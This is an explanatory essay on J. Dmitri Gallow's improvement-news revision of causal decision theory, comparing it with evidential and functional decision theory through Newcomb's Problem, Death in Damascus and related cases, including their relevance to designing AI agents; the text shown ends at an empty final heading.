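# J. Dmitri Gallow's causal decision theory and the choice of a decision theory for AI agents

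## Newcomb's Problem and three theories of rational choice

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she does not know everything about her situation. Most decision theorists agree that she should pick the act with the highest expected value, the average value of its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), she should judge an act by what she can expect it to cause, holding fixed everything it cannot influence. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), the best act is the one she would be most glad to learn she had performed. Functional decision theory (FDT) is newer and grew out of research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision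 procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure.

J. Dmitri Gallow defends a revised form of CDT. Gallow received a doctorate in philosophy from the University of Michigan in 2014 and is now an associate professor at the University of Southern California, according to *J. Dmitri Gallow* in the online directory PhilPeople. In 2023 Gallow was a fellow at the Center for AI Safety, which wanted philosophers to clarify the concepts that safety researchers use, according to the center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. Gallow worked there on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as staying in existence. Gallow had already published the revision of CDT in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020).

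### The game show

Gallow starts from Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Gallow's version, you are a celebrity playing a game show for charity. Behind door #1 is either $1,000,000 or nothing, and behind door #2 is $10,000. You may open door #1 alone, or open both doors and take whatever you find. Before the taping, the producers had AI bots analyse your social media accounts and predict your choice. The producers put the million behind door #1 if the bots predicted that you would open only that door, and put nothing there if the bots predicted that you would open both. The bots are 51% reliable, meaning that whichever choice you make, the probability that they predicted it is 51%. You learn all of this once filming begins.

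| | Million behind door #1 | Nothing behind door #1 |
|---|---|---|
| Open only door #1 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Open both doors | $1,010,000 | $10,000 |

Other authors usually make the predictor far more accurate. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses one who is right 99% of the time, and a sure prize of only $1,000. Gallow's less accurate bots are believable. The philosopher Arif Ahmed dismissed even a 90% predictor as science fiction, but *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) shows how a predictor with present-day technology could exploit statistical patterns among people to predict well enough that EDT and CDT recommend different choices.

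An agent who follows EDT ranks acts by what Gallow calls their desirability. She considers each state of nature, a full specification of everything relevant that her act does not cause (here, whether the million is behind door #1), and weights the outcome in that state by the probability of the state given the act:

D(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × D(KA)

K runs over the states of nature, Pr(K | A) is the probability of K given act A, and D(KA) measures how good things are if she does A in state K. Gallow lets dollars stand for value. The desirability of opening one door is 0.51 × $1,000,000 + 0.49 × $0 = $510,000. The desirability of opening both is 0.49 × $1,010,000 + 0.51 × $10,000 = $500,000, so she leaves door #2 shut. The bots need to be only slightly better than chance for this result. With these prizes, opening one door is more desirable whenever their reliability is above 50.5%.

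Gallow finds the choice easy and goes the other way. The million is there or it is not, and in either case opening both doors gets you $10,000 more. That is causal dominance: one act does better than another in every state of nature. CDT captures the point with a different quantity, utility, which weights each state by its unconditional probability:

U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × D(KA)

Causal decision theory differs from evidential decision theory only in using Pr(K) in place of Pr(K | A). This change removes from the evaluation whatever the act merely indicates about the state of nature and keeps what the act causes.

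Utility still depends on your act probabilities, that is, on how likely you think you are to choose each act. Call your probability of opening both doors *b*. The million is there with probability 0.49 if you open both and 0.51 if you open one, so overall its probability is 0.49*b* + 0.51(1 − *b*), or 0.51 − 0.02*b*. This gives

U(one door) = $510,000 − $20,000*b*

U(both doors) = $520,000 − $20,000*b*

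As you become more confident that you will open both doors, the expected payoff of each act falls by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at $10,000. Orthodox CDT, on which you maximise utility calculated from your current probabilities, therefore favours opening both doors at every value of *b*.

EDT's two figures also lie on these lines, at opposite ends. The $510,000 is the utility of opening one door for someone certain to do so (*b* = 0), and the $500,000 is the utility of opening both for someone certain to do that (*b* = 1). EDT thus evaluates each act from a different state of opinion, whereas CDT evaluates both from the same one. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes this contrast in statistical terms as the difference between an association and a causal effect. Among many contestants, those who open one door will average $10,000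 more than those who open both. Yet if someone made every contestant open both doors after the producers had left, nobody would lose anything, and those who would otherwise have opened one door would each gain $10,000. Defenders of one-boxing, the philosophers' term for leaving the sure prize behind, take the first comparison as evidence that their choice is rational. Gallow answers this argument in *Riches and Rationality*.

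### The tickle defence

Some defenders of EDT deny that it tells you to give up the $10,000. They point out that you can usually feel which way you are leaning before you decide. This feeling, which philosophers call a tickle, is already evidence about what the bots predicted. Once you have taken it into account, your choice may give you no further evidence. Suppose that, given the tickle, the probability of the million is *p* whichever act you choose. Then the desirability of one door is $1,000,000*p* and the desirability of both is $1,000,000*p* + $10,000, so EDT favours both doors.

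Ellery Eells developed the defence so that it would not depend on a stray feeling. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, Eells held that a common cause can influence your act only through your beliefs and desires. If you know those, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction. Eells called this self-knowledge a metatickle, and it is supposed to be available even when you feel no tickle.

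Gallow accepts that tickles can be informative but denies that they always make the act itself uninformative. You may lack introspective access to your own probabilities and desires. Or you may know them well enough without knowing exactly how they will determine your choice, so that the choice still gives you new information. Gallow's third reply concerns people who do not follow EDT. Someone who opens one door without thinking has gone through no deliberation that could make her act uninformative, yet EDT still implies that she chose rationally. This reply treats EDT as a standard for evaluating anyone's act, and Gallow grants that a defender who understands the theory differently may escape it. The first two replies require only that the agent have imperfect self-knowledge, as every human does.

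Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which perfect self-knowledge does not help EDT. There is a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how you would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. She sends the letter only if the house is clean and you will pay, or the house is infested and you will not. If you receive the letter, paying proves that the house is clean. A follower of EDT therefore pays, although the money does nothing about termites. Knowing her own inclinations does not break the link between paying and having a clean house, because the predictor's rule for sending the letter creates that link. The only exception is an agent already certain that she will refuse, because she cannot calculate probabilities conditional on paying, an act to which she assigns probability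 zero.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment organisation, agree with causal decision theorists that EDT respects too many correlations, but they think CDT respects too few. When a follower of CDT weighs an act, she imagines changing her physical movement and whatever that movement causes. A follower of FDT instead imagines changing the output of the decision function she is computing and everything that depends on that output, including the verdict of any predictor who worked through the same function beforehand.

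Yudkowsky and Soares give the analogy of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048 and show 7336. Neither display causes the other, yet it makes no sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. A predictor who builds an accurate model of you is like the second calculator. In their version of Newcomb's Problem, if your procedure's output is "one box", the million is there with probability 99%, and your expected payoff is $990,000. If the output is "two boxes", the probability falls to 1% and the expected payoff to $11,000, so on their theory you should take one box.

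The causal decision theorist will object that the predictor has already left, so taking both boxes gets you an extra $1,000 whatever is in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this comparison, though they do not claim that anything travels back in time. The comparison changes your act while holding the prediction fixed, which to them is like imagining a working calculator showing the wrong sum. Dominance therefore cannot settle the dispute, because whether taking two boxes dominates taking one depends on what you hold fixed, and the theories disagree about what to hold fixed.

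FDT agrees with CDT when the correlation has some other source, as in the standard example of the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and survival $1,000,000. On the standard reading of EDT, you abstain because smoking would be strong evidence that you have the lesion. On CDT and FDT, you smoke. Your chance of cancer does not depend on a prediction of your decision, so a different output from your decision procedure would not change it. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example only for historical reasons. They think it is badly confused, because if everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke and the correlation on which the reasoning relies would disappear.

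FDT's recommendation in Gallow's game show depends on how the bots reach 51% accuracy. They might use your posts to reconstruct how you reason about a choice like this one. Their prediction then depends on your decision procedure, and FDT gives the same figures as EDT, $510,000 for one door and $500,000 for both. Or they might rely on a tendency of contestants of a certain age to open one door. Your age does not depend on what your decision procedure outputs, so FDT treats this case like the lesion and recommends opening both. The bots might also combine the two methods. Changing your output from both doors to one costs you $10,000, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of the million by more than one percentage point. Since the whole gap between 49% and 51% is two points, FDT favours one door only if more than half of the bots' edge comes from modelling your reasoning.

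Neal draws nearly the same distinction from within CDT. Neal argues that you should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns. But near-perfect prediction would require simulating the contestant's thoughts, and on a functionalist view of the mind (roughly, that the right computation is enough for consciousness) the simulation would be conscious too. You could not then tell whether you were the contestant or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice causes the million to be put in the box, and CDT itself favours taking one box. FDT reaches the same verdict without any doubt about who you are. However, an agent can use FDT only if she already knows which things depend on her procedure's output, and Gallow's bots show how much this knowledge can matter. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no general method for getting it from observation, and call this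 perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* notes that few academic decision theorists have taken up FDT. Levinstein and Soares (2020) did defend it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which appeared in the same journal and year as Gallow's paper. Alignment researchers had a practical reason to care about FDT, because a program can be copied, read and run in advance, while few people will ever meet an accurate predictor of their thoughts. Yudkowsky and Soares expected AI systems to face Newcomb-like dilemmas frequently, both with one another and with programmers who act on predictions of what a system will do.

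Their simplest example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who reason identically, in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Under CDT, each defects because her choice does not affect her twin's, and each receives $1,000. Under FDT, each treats the two choices as one output of the same reasoning and cooperates. Software agents could face this situation because software is routinely copied, whereas a human's perfect twin is fictional.

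The issue is slightly different when agents can read each other's source code. CliqueBot, an example in *Math for AI safety* (2026), is a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, so two CliqueBots cooperate with each other. A programmer can see the appeal of this design without a new decision theory, because the opponent reads the code and the code therefore has a causal effect on the opponent's move. Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, distinguishes the question of which acts are rational from the question of which decision theory it would be best to program into an AI. One could accept Gallow's answer to the first question and still be undecided about the second.

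### Two kinds of news

Causal decision theorists have long accused EDT of "managing the news", which means favouring acts that bring good news over acts that do good. Their remedy was to ignore any evidence an act provides about matters outside your control. Gallow thinks this ignores too much, because an act can provide evidence not only that the world you are in is good, but also that the act itself is well placed to make the world better.

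Opening only door #1 gives you news of the first kind. It raises the probability of the million to 51%, from the 49% you would assign if you opened both, but Gallow holds that this news about what the producers have already provided is no reason to do anything. Gallow does count news of the second kind, improvement news, in an act's favour. This is news about how much better or worse the act makes things than an alternative would. The game show offers no improvement news, because opening both doors gets you exactly $10,000 more than opening one in either state of nature, so learning what you have chosen cannot change your estimate of the improvement. Gallow's theory and orthodox CDT therefore agree about Newcomb's Problem. They can disagree only where the difference in value between two acts varies from one state to another and your choice is evidence about which state you are in.

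## Death in Damascus and Gallow's revision of causal decision theory

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced Death in Damascus in 1978, basing it on an old tale about a man who flees from Death and meets him in the city he has fled to. In Gallow's version, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has already predicted which city you will choose and is waiting in the city he predicted. If you go to the city where he is, you die; otherwise you live. Death predicts well, but with a bias towards Damascus. The probability that he is in the city you choose is 90% if you go to Damascus, but only 60% if you go to Aleppo. Living is worth 10 to you, dying is worth 0, and you care about nothing else.

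| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Damascus | 10 | 0 |

Neither act dominates the other, so orthodox CDT has to rely on your probabilities for Death's location. These depend on *a*, your probability of going to Aleppo. Death is in Damascus with probability 0.4*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*), or 0.9 − 0.5*a*, which gives

U(Aleppo) = 9 − 5*a*

U(Damascus) = 1 + 5*a*

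The two are equal when *a* is 4/5. Suppose you start undecided, with *a* at 1/2. Aleppo then has a utility of 6.5 and Damascus 3.5, so you decide on Aleppo. But your decision is evidence that Death is in Aleppo. As *a* approaches 1, the utility of Aleppo falls to 4 and that of Damascus rises to 6, so orthodox CDT favours Damascus. If you change your mind, *a* drops towards 0, where Aleppo has a utility of 9 and Damascus 1, and orthodox CDT favours Aleppo again.

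### Is instability a fault?

What disturbs Gallow most about this instability is that you can foresee it. Before you decide, you know that choosing Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there. Orthodox CDT ignores this until you have chosen, and then treats it as a reason to reconsider.

Gallow adds in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that a permission which lapses whenever you use it is not a genuine permission. Prohibitions can lapse in the same way. Suppose that Death is replaced by a fairy godmother who leaves a cake in the city where she expects you, and that the other numbers stay the same. If you are more than 80% confident that you will go to Aleppo, orthodox CDT forbids you to go to Damascus, but if you decide on Damascus anyway, it requires you to go there. Gallow calls such permissions and prohibitions "fickle" in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*.

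Unstable cases can arise without a predictor. In one of Gallow's examples, you travel back in time to save the library of Alexandria, knowing from the history books that it burned. One of two generals has orders to start the fire, and you can stop only one. Since the library burns, whichever general you stop will be the one without the orders.

Some defenders of orthodox CDT see no fault here. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, argues that the theory's later advice updates its earlier advice rather than retracting it. We distrust an adviser who wavers for no reason, but we expect an adviser to change her advice when she gets new information. On this view, each recommendation is correct for the beliefs you hold at the time, and it is a mistake to hold the theory to a recommendation based on beliefs you have given up.

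James Joyce, another defender, makes a stronger demand, which Armendt describes as a requirement to use all the free information you can get before you act, including what you learn by watching yourself deliberate. You become more confident that you will choose the act that currently looks better, recalculate the utilities, and continue until neither act looks better. In Gallow's case you stop at *a* = 4/5, where both acts have a utility of 5, and may then pick either. Armendt does not require you to reach that point, because deliberation takes time and it can be rational to act sooner. But if you can see that you would end in a tie, Armendt's practical advice is to "just pick".

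Joyce's procedure does take the foreseeable information into account, but it leaves you indifferent between the two cities. You survive with probability 40% if you pick Aleppo and only 10% if you pick Damascus. A causal decision theorist can answer that these figures merely reflect where Death probably is, which you cannot change. The same answer justified taking both prizes in Newcomb's Problem. Gallow therefore needs a way to count the difference in survival probability in Aleppo's favor without also counting the million dollars as a reason to leave the $10,000 behind.

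### Comparing improvement news

Gallow's solution is to compare the two acts within each state of nature before weighting the states. The improvement news that act A gives, relative to B, is

I(A over B) = Σ Pr(K | A) × [D(KA) − D(KB)]

The probabilities are conditional on the act, as in EDT. But they now apply to the difference between the acts, so anything you would receive whichever act you chose cancels out. In Death in Damascus:

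Aleppo: 0.6 × (0 − 10) + 0.4 × (10 − 0) = −2

Damascus: 0.9 × (0 − 10) + 0.1 × (10 − 0) = −8

Choosing either city is bad news, because it indicates that you would probably have done better to go to the other. Choosing Aleppo is less bad news, so you should go to Aleppo. The calculation does not use your probabilities for your own acts, so the advice stays the same as you make up your mind. The gap between the two scores, here 6, measures the strength of your reason to prefer Aleppo. In the fairy godmother case, the signs are reversed. Damascus scores 8 and Aleppo 2, so you should go to Damascus however confident you were of going to Aleppo.

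In Newcomb's Problem, the million appears in both terms of the subtraction, so it cancels. Opening both doors scores $10,000 and opening one scores −$10,000, however reliable the bots are, so you open both.

EDT also favours Aleppo, because you have a 40% chance of surviving if you go there and a 10% chance if you go to Damascus. FDT does too if Death makes his predictions by modelling how you decide. EDT compares how well you can expect to do given each choice (4 against 1, with survival worth 10), while Gallow's theory compares how far you can expect each choice to fall short of the other.

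### Three or more acts

With three acts, these pairwise comparisons can conflict. In Gallow's Improvement Cycle, you must take one of three boxes, P, Q or R. If the predictor expected you to take P, she put $50 in R. If she expected Q, she put $150 in P, and if she expected R, she put $100 in Q. In each case she left the other two boxes empty. She is right 80% of the time, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have predicted either of the boxes you didn't take. Each row below shows how much money you should expect in each box, given your choice.

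| | In P | In Q | In R |
|---|---|---|---|
| You take P | $15 | $10 | $40 |
| You take Q | $120 | $10 | $5 |
| You take R | $15 | $80 | $5 |

If you take P, you expect P to hold $5 more than Q. If you take Q, you expect Q to hold $110 less than P. Your reason to prefer P to Q therefore has a strength of 5 + 110 = 115. By the same method, your reason to prefer Q to R has a strength of 80, and your reason to prefer R to P has a strength of 15. If you act on all three reasons, you prefer P to Q, Q to R, and R to P.

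David James Barnett (not the Barnett of the Oxford thesis on decision theory for AI) agrees with Gallow about choices between two acts. His *Graded Ratifiability* (2022) defends a theory that uses only pairwise comparisons and so allows circular preferences. Gallow thinks circular preferences are irrational and probably impossible. If you prefer P to Q and Q to R, you are disposed to trade R for Q and then Q for P. That amounts to trading R for P, so you cannot also be firmly disposed to trade P for R.

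Gallow's full theory, managing the improvement news (MIN), breaks the circle at its weakest point:

1. List every pairwise preference you have a reason to hold, with the strongest reason first.
2. Work down the list, and strike out any preference that would complete a circle with those you have kept above it.
3. Read the ranking off the preferences that remain.

Here the list is P over Q (115), Q over R (80) and R over P (15). The last entry would complete a cycle, so you strike it out and rank P first, Q second and R third. If two reasons are equally strong, Gallow considers every consistent way of breaking the tie and permits any act that comes first under at least one of them.

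Gallow took the procedure from a voting method that Nicolaus Tideman published in 1987. Tideman ranks candidates by taking head-to-head results in order of the size of the majority, and Gallow replaces the size of the majority with the strength of the reason. MIN shares some of this method's attractive properties. An act that wins every pairwise comparison always ranks first overall, and adding a duplicate of an act never changes how you should rank the others.

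Orthodox CDT lacks the second property if you begin by thinking every act equally likely. Suppose five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, and the fairy godmother has left the cake. Your probability of going to Aleppo starts at 5/6, above the 4/5 threshold, so orthodox CDT recommends Aleppo. With one road to each city, it would have recommended Damascus. MIN recommends Damascus in both cases. A defender of orthodox CDT could say that duplicating a road should not change the probability of the original road. Gallow replies that the reversal can still happen. If the one road to Aleppo starts with a probability of 5/11, adding a second road with the same probability leaves only 1/11 for Damascus, which puts Aleppo above the threshold.

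MIN can also favour a safe option that orthodox CDT never favours. In Gallow's Frustrator, boxes A and B are risky and box C always holds $40. If the predictor expected you to take A, she put $100 in B, and if she expected B, she put $100 in A. If she expected C, she put $40 in each of A and B. With the same 80% reliability, taking A or B has an expected payoff of $14. Orthodox CDT still ranks at least one of them above C, because the average of their utilities is at least $42 whatever your act probabilities. Under MIN, C beats each of them with a strength of 24.

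Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argued against CDT using cases with a safe option. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, replies that CDT recommends the risky option only if you assume the agent is risk-neutral. A causal decision theorist could adopt a risk-averse version of the theory, or dismiss the intuition that favours the safe option on the ground that risk aversion is irrational. MIN recommends the safe option without assuming risk aversion.

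### Choosing a dominated act

The main drawback of MIN is that it sometimes ranks an act above another that causally dominates it. Gallow illustrates this with Spencer and Wells's Semi-Frustrator case. You point to a black box or a white box and receive its contents. The predictor put $100 in whichever box she expected you not to choose. If you point with your left hand, she is certain to have predicted correctly. If you point with your right hand, she is right only half the time, but you pay a fee of, say, $1.

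Pointing with your left hand is better in every state because it gets you the same box without the fee. But if you use your left hand, you are certain to get nothing, while with your right hand you can expect $49.

MIN recommends the right hand. Your reason to prefer black with the left hand to black with the right has a strength of only 2, twice the fee. Your reason to prefer black with the right hand to white with the left has a strength of 98. The same holds with the colours exchanged, so the four preferences form a circle: right-black over left-white, left-white over right-white, right-white over left-black, and left-black over right-black. The two preferences based on dominance are tied as the weakest, and you must drop one of them to break the circle. A right-hand act comes first whichever you drop, so MIN permits both right-hand acts and ranks both left-hand acts below them.

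Gallow's dominance argument for taking both prizes in Newcomb's Problem still holds despite this. Under MIN you always have some reason to prefer a dominating act. Only a circle of preferences can override that reason, and Newcomb's Problem has only two acts, too few to form a circle.

To explain how choosing a dominated act could be rational, Gallow asks you to imagine that God will give you as many days in heaven as you name. Whatever number you choose, a higher one would have been better, but it does not follow that every choice is impermissible. In the Semi-Frustrator too, you have a reason to prefer some other act to each of the four, and Gallow says that "Everyone's sin is no one's sin". The comparison explains why a dominated act can still be permissible, but not why you should prefer the right hand. That preference depends on the relative strengths of the reasons, and so on accepting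 that improvement news is the right way to measure them.

### The Sure Thing Principle

Besides dominance, the Sure Thing Principle is also at stake. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed it in 1954, and Gallow considers a causal version. Suppose your choice between options A and B has no influence on whether some event E happens, and that A and B are equally rational on the supposition that E does not happen. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B on the supposition that E happens. For example, suppose someone offers you a bet that the world will end tonight. If it does end, nobody will pay anyone, so you can decide whether to bet by supposing that it will not.

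Orthodox CDT satisfies this principle, but Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory can. A stable theory, in the sense of the proof, ranks all the acts using only their values in each state and the probability of each state given each act. The proof also assumes that an act is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative. Finally, it assumes that only expected values matter to an agent who is neutral about risk, so that a 50% chance of $100 counts the same as a sure $50.

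For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that A yields 1 and B yields 0, whatever you choose. Otherwise, a perfect predictor has arranged for the act you choose to yield 0 and the other to yield 1. In the first case, A is better. In the second, the acts are symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.

If you choose A, you expect B to do better by 0.8, and if you choose B, you expect A to do better by 1. Under the Sure Thing Principle, this difference cannot affect the ranking, because you must ignore any state in which both acts have the same value. Adding such a state, with a higher probability given one choice than given the other, would shrink one gap and leave the other unchanged. Gaps of 0.8 and 1 must therefore lead to the same ranking as gaps of 1 and 1, the symmetrical case in which A and B are equal. So the theory has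 to rank A above B and also equal to it. With a slightly stronger assumption about hopeless acts, Gallow derives a similar contradiction from a weaker form of the principle, which applies only when both acts have exactly the same outcome if E does not happen.

The following example is not Gallow's, but applying Gallow's definitions to it shows what giving up even the weaker principle involves. Suppose Death is a perfect predictor, so that each city scores −10, and suppose there may also be an earthquake that would kill you in either city. You cannot influence the earthquake, but early tremors tend to send people to Aleppo, so its probability is 50% if you go to Aleppo and zero if you go to Damascus. By the Sure Thing Principle, you may ignore the earthquake and treat the cities as equal. Under MIN, Aleppo's score rises to −5 and you should go there. Yet you will die in either city, and Aleppo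 scores better only because the alternative would have been less likely to save you. This is a strange reason to go there, and a defender of orthodox CDT could fairly ask whether stability justifies accepting it.

### Death as a perfect predictor

Levinstein and Soares use a version of Death in Damascus in which the agent is already in Damascus, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1, and Death predicts perfectly. The agent values her life at $1,000. If she deliberates in Joyce's way, she stops when her probability of staying is 0.5005, and may then either stay or flee. Levinstein and Soares object that she may end up paying $1 to die in Aleppo when she could have died in Damascus without paying.

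Under FDT, she stays. If her decision procedure's output were "flee", Death's prediction would be "Aleppo", and she would lose both her life and the dollar. If the output were "stay", she would lose only her life. EDT gives the same advice, because learning that she had stayed would be better news by $1. Gallow does not discuss this version, but the verdict of MIN follows by calculation:

Staying: $0 − $999 = −$999

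Fleeing: −$1 − $1,000 = −$1,001

If she stays, Death is in Damascus, and fleeing would have saved her life for a $1 fare. If she flees, Death is in Aleppo, and staying would have saved both her life and the fare. Staying has the better improvement news by $2, so MIN recommends staying, as EDT and FDT do.

They also agree about a case of Arif Ahmed's that Levinstein and Soares discuss. Fleeing is now free, but for $1 you can buy a truly random coin and use it to choose your city. Death can predict whether you will buy the coin but not how it will land. You are certain to die without the coin but have an even chance of living if you buy it. Orthodox CDT recommends against buying, because the coin has a utility of $499 and at least one of the two cities always has a utility of $500 or more. EDT and FDT recommend buying it. Calculation shows that MIN does too if Death is equally likely to be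 in either city when you buy. Buying then scores −$1 against either city, while going to a city without the coin scores −$499 against buying.

The agreement ends when Levinstein and Soares add Mount Olympus as a third destination. Death again predicts perfectly, and travel between the cities is free. Dying in either city is worth $0 and surviving there $1,000. Climbing Olympus is worth $500 if Death meets you there, because you get to talk to the gods, and −$1 if he does not. Each city causally dominates Olympus. EDT and FDT still recommend the climb, since Death will be wherever you go and Olympus is the best place to meet him. These payoffs imply that MIN ranks Olympus last. Climbing scores −$500 against either city, because you get $500 when Death is on the mountain but would have survived in the city and got $1,000. Going to a city scores $1 against climbing. Unlike the Semi-Frustrator,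 this case has no circle of preferences to override dominance, so an agent who follows MIN goes to Aleppo or Damascus, dies there and gets $0.

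## The envelope game and the argument that one-boxers end up richer

In Newcomb's Problem, as in the Mount Olympus case, followers of some theories end up richer than followers of others. One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" They argue that a theory that recommends taking both boxes is wrong, because everyone can foresee that two-boxers will leave with less money on average.

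In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky judges every decision theory by its success, under the slogan "Rational agents should WIN". He wants us to look at which agents leave with the most money and infer what is reasonable from what they do. On this view, a rational agent never envies another agent's mere choice, because she could have made that choice herself. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly support FDT by comparing what followers of each theory can expect to win.

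In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis replied that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million in front of them when they chose, because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". But Lewis admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this reply. He tried to find a case where people who follow EDT end up poorer, by imagining a predictor who leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT condemns. The case is impossible because once the predictor announces his policy, making that choice becomes excellent news, so EDT recommends it. Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

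Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Lewis's reply with a case called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, one-boxers will be richer, although each of them gains nothing by leaving $1,000 behind. Wells thinks Newcomb's Problem is similar. If the predictor scans your brain for a property that one-boxers tend to have, he is rewarding that property. Yudkowsky would reject the comparison because his predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, however she arrives at that decision, and you can choose how many boxes to take, unlike your eye colour. Wells can answer that by the time you choose, you have no more control over the scan than over your eye colour.

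The argument also assumes that followers of EDT take one box, which supporters of the tickle defence deny. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that the defence works for some forms of deliberation. *Tickles, iteration, and habits* (Easwaran, Levinstein and Shear, 2026) compares the theories in several variations of the problem. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, concrete instances have messy features that complicate the analysis, and FDT recommends one box in some versions and two in others.

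### From wealth held to wealth created

Gallow answers the argument in a dialogue, *Riches and Rationality*. Erica has taken one box and won $1,000,000, and Chloe has taken two and won $1,000. An AI bot called Newcomb predicted their choices with 90% reliability. Erica reasons that if they played many times, she would average $900,000 and Chloe $101,000, so she thinks Chloe chose irrationally.

Chloe could deny that rationality has any connection with wealth, but she finds that drastic. Instead, she objects that Erica's imagined long run has more millions in it, and suggests that a fair comparison would look at how each act would do in the same long run. She first proposes that an act is irrational if the alternative would earn more in the long run you expect given that act. By this standard, Erica's choice is irrational, because she would have made $1,000 more per game by taking both boxes.

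The proposal fails in another game, where the bot puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it predicts you won't open. It is right 80% of the time. If you always open the black door, you average $20, but you would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The reverse is true if you always open the white door, so both choices are irrational under the proposal.

Chloe next compares strategies, such as opening each door half the time. If she follows this strategy, the money is behind each door equally often in the long run, and she calculates that every strategy would then average $50. Erica points out that Chloe herself would not get $50, because the bot can predict her individual choices. When the money is behind the black door, she opens it only 20% of the time, and she averages $20. With the money placed this way, the other strategies average $50 only if the bot cannot predict them, so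 Chloe has compared a predictable player with unpredictable ones.

Chloe's third proposal removes this unfairness by treating every player, including herself, as unpredictable. When there are two options, this amounts to the deliberational form of CDT that Joyce defends. Erica replies that Chloe is now judging herself by a long run she knows she will never face, and uses a game about envelopes to illustrate the problem.

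### The envelope game

You may take one of two envelopes, X or Y. A bot that is 90% reliable has predicted which one you will take. Y always contains $20. X contains $100 if the bot predicted that you would take Y, and nothing if it predicted that you would take X.

| | Bot predicted X | Bot predicted Y |
|---|---|---|
| Take X | $0 | $100 |
| Take Y | $20 | $20 |

Let *x* be your probability of taking X. The $100 is there with probability 0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*), so the utility of X is $90 − $80*x*, and that of Y is $20. The two are equal when *x* is 7/8. If Chloe takes X 7/8 of the time, she averages $10 on those occasions and $20 on the rest, which comes to $11.25 a game. Erica takes Y every time and gets $20 a game. Chloe tries to say that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run, but she sees that this is false because she could have taken Y every time and made $20 a game.

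Chloe then gives up looking for a single long run in which to compare everyone. Her fourth proposal judges each player in her own long run, by how much wealth her choice created. To find this amount, subtract what the alternative would have brought her from what she got. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's Problem creates $1,000, and taking one destroys $1,000. Opening either door destroys $60, so you may open either. For two acts, wealth created is the same quantity as improvement news, and Chloe has arrived at Gallow's rule. (Choices among three or more acts need the full MIN procedure.)

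Chloe defends the measure by comparing Erica to an heir, whose large fortune does not show that she invests wisely if she inherited most of it. Erica asks why they cannot just count how much each player's fortune grew during the game. Chloe asks her to imagine that the bot had paid the million into her bank account the day before, so that her only choice was whether to take the $1,000. Erica agrees that this version is the same in every relevant respect, yet in it leaving the $1,000 behind would not increase her fortune. Chloe concludes that they should compare each player's earnings with what that player would have earned by making the other choice.

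Applied to the envelopes, her measure gives these results:

| | Average won | Average in the other envelope | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | −$10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | −$70 |

Gallow's rule requires you to take X, which destroys less wealth. EDT favours Y, because taking Y yields $20 on average and taking X yields $10. Gallow does not give FDT's verdict, but if the bot models your decision procedure, FDT also favours Y, because the output "Y" yields $20 on average and the output "X" yields $10.

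Erica calls Chloe's choice silly, and it is awkward that Chloe abandoned her third proposal because it left her with $11.25 when she could have had $20, since her fourth leaves her with $10. With these prizes, Gallow's rule favours X however reliable the bot is, so Chloe would do worse against a more accurate bot, and against a perfect predictor she would open an empty envelope every time. Chloe accepts that the world can "punish rationality with poverty".

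This is harder to accept than the loss of the million in Newcomb's Problem, where a two-boxer can tell every one-boxer that taking both boxes would have made her $1,000 richer. In the envelope game, neither envelope dominates the other. Someone who takes X would usually have got $20 more from Y, and someone who takes Y would usually have got $80 more from X. The case for X depends entirely on comparing these two losses. Also, the $100 that a Y-taker leaves behind is usually there only because the bot predicted that she would take Y.

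### What a designer has reason to build

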